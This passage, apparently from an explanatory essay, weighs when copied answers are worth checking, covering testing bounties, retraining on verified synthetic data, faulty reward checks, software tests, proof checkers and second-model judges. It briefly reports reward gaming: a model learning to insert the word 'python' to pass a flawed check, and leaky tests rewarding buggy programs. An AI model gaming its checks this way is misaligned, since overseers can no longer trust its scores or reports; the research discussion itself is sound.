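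In the main example, testing with a bounty reduces the chance that agents settle on replacing sound machines from 31 percent to zero. But the chance that they settle on keeping faulty ones rises from 8 to 14 percent, because tests that miss the fault discourage later agents. If the machines are equally likely to be sound or faulty, the overall error rate falls from 19 to 7 percent. In another example, doubling the bounty raises the chance of keeping faulty machines from 1/9 to 1/8.

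*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a similar unrewarded benefit. In its model, people who study their own situation also add to general knowledge that everyone uses. Accurate personal advice from AI gives them less reason to study, and if they cut their effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. The paper suggests making the advice less precise. In Le's model, easy checks achieve a similar aim without making anyone's answers worse, but they would work less well for advice that users can't test quickly.

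### Training on checked answers

A developer that checks a model's output before training on it keeps much of the benefit, so it has a stronger reason to check. How much this training can improve a model depends on the check.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed retraining on verified synthetic data in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They studied linear regression, in which a model estimates how strongly each input affects a result. The model generates data, a verifier discards the data that disagree too much with its knowledge, and the model retrains on the rest. One round usually helps if the verifier is fairly accurate, because discarding bad examples removes random error. Over many rounds, however, the model's estimate converges on the verifier's.

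Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's best estimate is 9, and the model starts at 13. If every round halves the distance between the model and the verifier, the model's estimates are 11, 10, 9.5 and so on towards 9. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A stricter verifier would make the model converge faster, but still to 9. If the true value later moved to 12 and nobody updated the verifier, the error would be 3 again, even though every example had passed the check.

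Yi and colleagues found the early part of this pattern in neural networks. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its final error score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had learned from all 60,000, so the generator was drawing on them indirectly. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

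Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also studied regression, but with a verifier that has access to the truth and accepts any answer within a chosen margin of it. Even with this verifier, if the developer updates only some of the model's parameters, tightening the margin first lowers the error and then raises it, partly because too few examples pass.

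Some randomness in the model's answers also helps. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the examples that pass a strict check are mostly those it already got right, so it learns little from them. If its answers vary more, a strict check can select the ones that happen to correct its mistakes. Too much randomness makes the results worse.

Reinforcement learning can work with many more false alarms than the rule for a single agent allows. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training improves a model whenever the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, that is, when d + (1 − r) > 1. The GPT-6-astra programs easily meet this condition. A training run can discard a right answer that the check rejects, whereas a single agent has to spend resources exploring.

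According to Gupta and Joshi, the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment they describe, reversing the reward on 40 percent of questions reduced a model's score on a mathematics test only from 76 to 72 percent. In another, the check wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 86 percent when trained with a sound check.

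Average scores can hide such problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that incomplete software tests did little harm to a model's overall performance, but close to half of the reward the tests wrongly gave was for programs with real bugs.

### Running code and checking proofs

Running a copied pandas call takes seconds, so c_v is close to zero and an agent should nearly always run it. Checking whether a whole program does what its users need is much harder. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined AI agents' solutions to real software problems and found that the software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of those that passed the tests. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest dated from late 2025, so current agents may do better.

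Tests also reject working code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems from the same collection, limited to ones that models often failed. At least 59 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole collection, because models are more likely to fail problems with such tests.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. A theorem cannot go out of date, so one check is enough for everyone who copies it. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what the author meant to prove. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that found thousands of possible faults, including statements that were true for trivial reasons and statements that nobody could prove. An agent that copies a checked proof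 should still compare the statement with the original question.

### Looking up a source

Looking something up usually takes little effort, but it counts as a check only if the source is closer to the facts than the demonstrator is. The pandas release notes qualify, because the developers who wrote them also decided what fillna() accepts. A blog post might not, because the chatbot that gave the copied answer could also have written the post.

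Comparing an answer with a source can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that four versions of common answer-checking programs accepted only 54 to 95 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one but written differently. The reference can also be wrong, as were 11 percent of the solutions in a widely used set of programming problems.

### Laboratory and field trials

A trial of a new drug or crop can take years, and its cost may be well above the limit of c(1 − c). Exploring from scratch may cost more than the answer is worth. The agent would then drop a proposal that failed its trial, instead of looking for another. If using a bad proposal costs H, a trial is better than using the proposal untested when

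c_v < (1 − a)H

Testing a copied answer can be worthwhile even when the test is expensive, if failure would do enough harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI makes work cheaper while slow feedback and scarce experts keep checking expensive, and that this difference pushes companies to use unchecked results.

Asking a language model whether an experiment would work could help a chemist waste fewer experiments, but it can't replace running them. *FREA* (2026) tested how well leading models judged whether chemical reactions were feasible. Among reactions proposed as steps for making a target molecule, the models rejected only 45 to 58 percent of those that experts considered infeasible. Even that could improve the odds of a successful trial. If 60 percent of proposals are feasible and a model rejects half of the infeasible ones and none of the feasible ones, 75 percent of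 the remaining proposals are feasible.

### Asking a second model

Asking a second model usually takes fewer resources than any trial, and its agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a copied answer has a 90 percent chance of being right. If a second model never rejects a right answer and catches 95 percent of wrong ones, its agreement raises that chance to 99.4 percent. If it catches only half of wrong ones, as in the chemistry test, the chance rises to 94.7 percent.

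A model's judgement of its own answer is even weaker evidence. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. The odds of a wrong judgement were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, mainly because models tended to approve their own mistakes.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 530 mathematics problems. They all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and the paper attributes the four of these that were genuine failures to conventions or assumptions the models shared. Agreement therefore seems more informative when models tend to make different mistakes, as they do with slips in arithmetic. It is weak evidence about a recent change in a software library, because models trained on the same old code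 are likely to give the same outdated answer.

### When to copy without checking

Bare copying is right when the source is so accurate that checking would reduce the agent's payoff more than the errors it would prevent, but the source's accuracy, a, is hard to know. At c = 0.3 and c_v = 0.05, an agent should stop checking a source once fewer than about 7 percent of its answers are wrong. To be 95 percent confident of this, it would need to check 41 answers in a row without finding an error. A source's record on common questions is also weak evidence of its accuracy on rare ones, and an agent that has stopped checking will not notice when the source goes out of date. Kiyani and colleagues' program therefore sends a few answers at random for the more laborious check, even when the easier one gives a confident result.

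An agent can also skip a separate check if using the answer will immediately and harmlessly reveal any mistake, as running the old fillna() call in a test environment does. It should still check code that deletes files or can fail silently, as groupby() code can.
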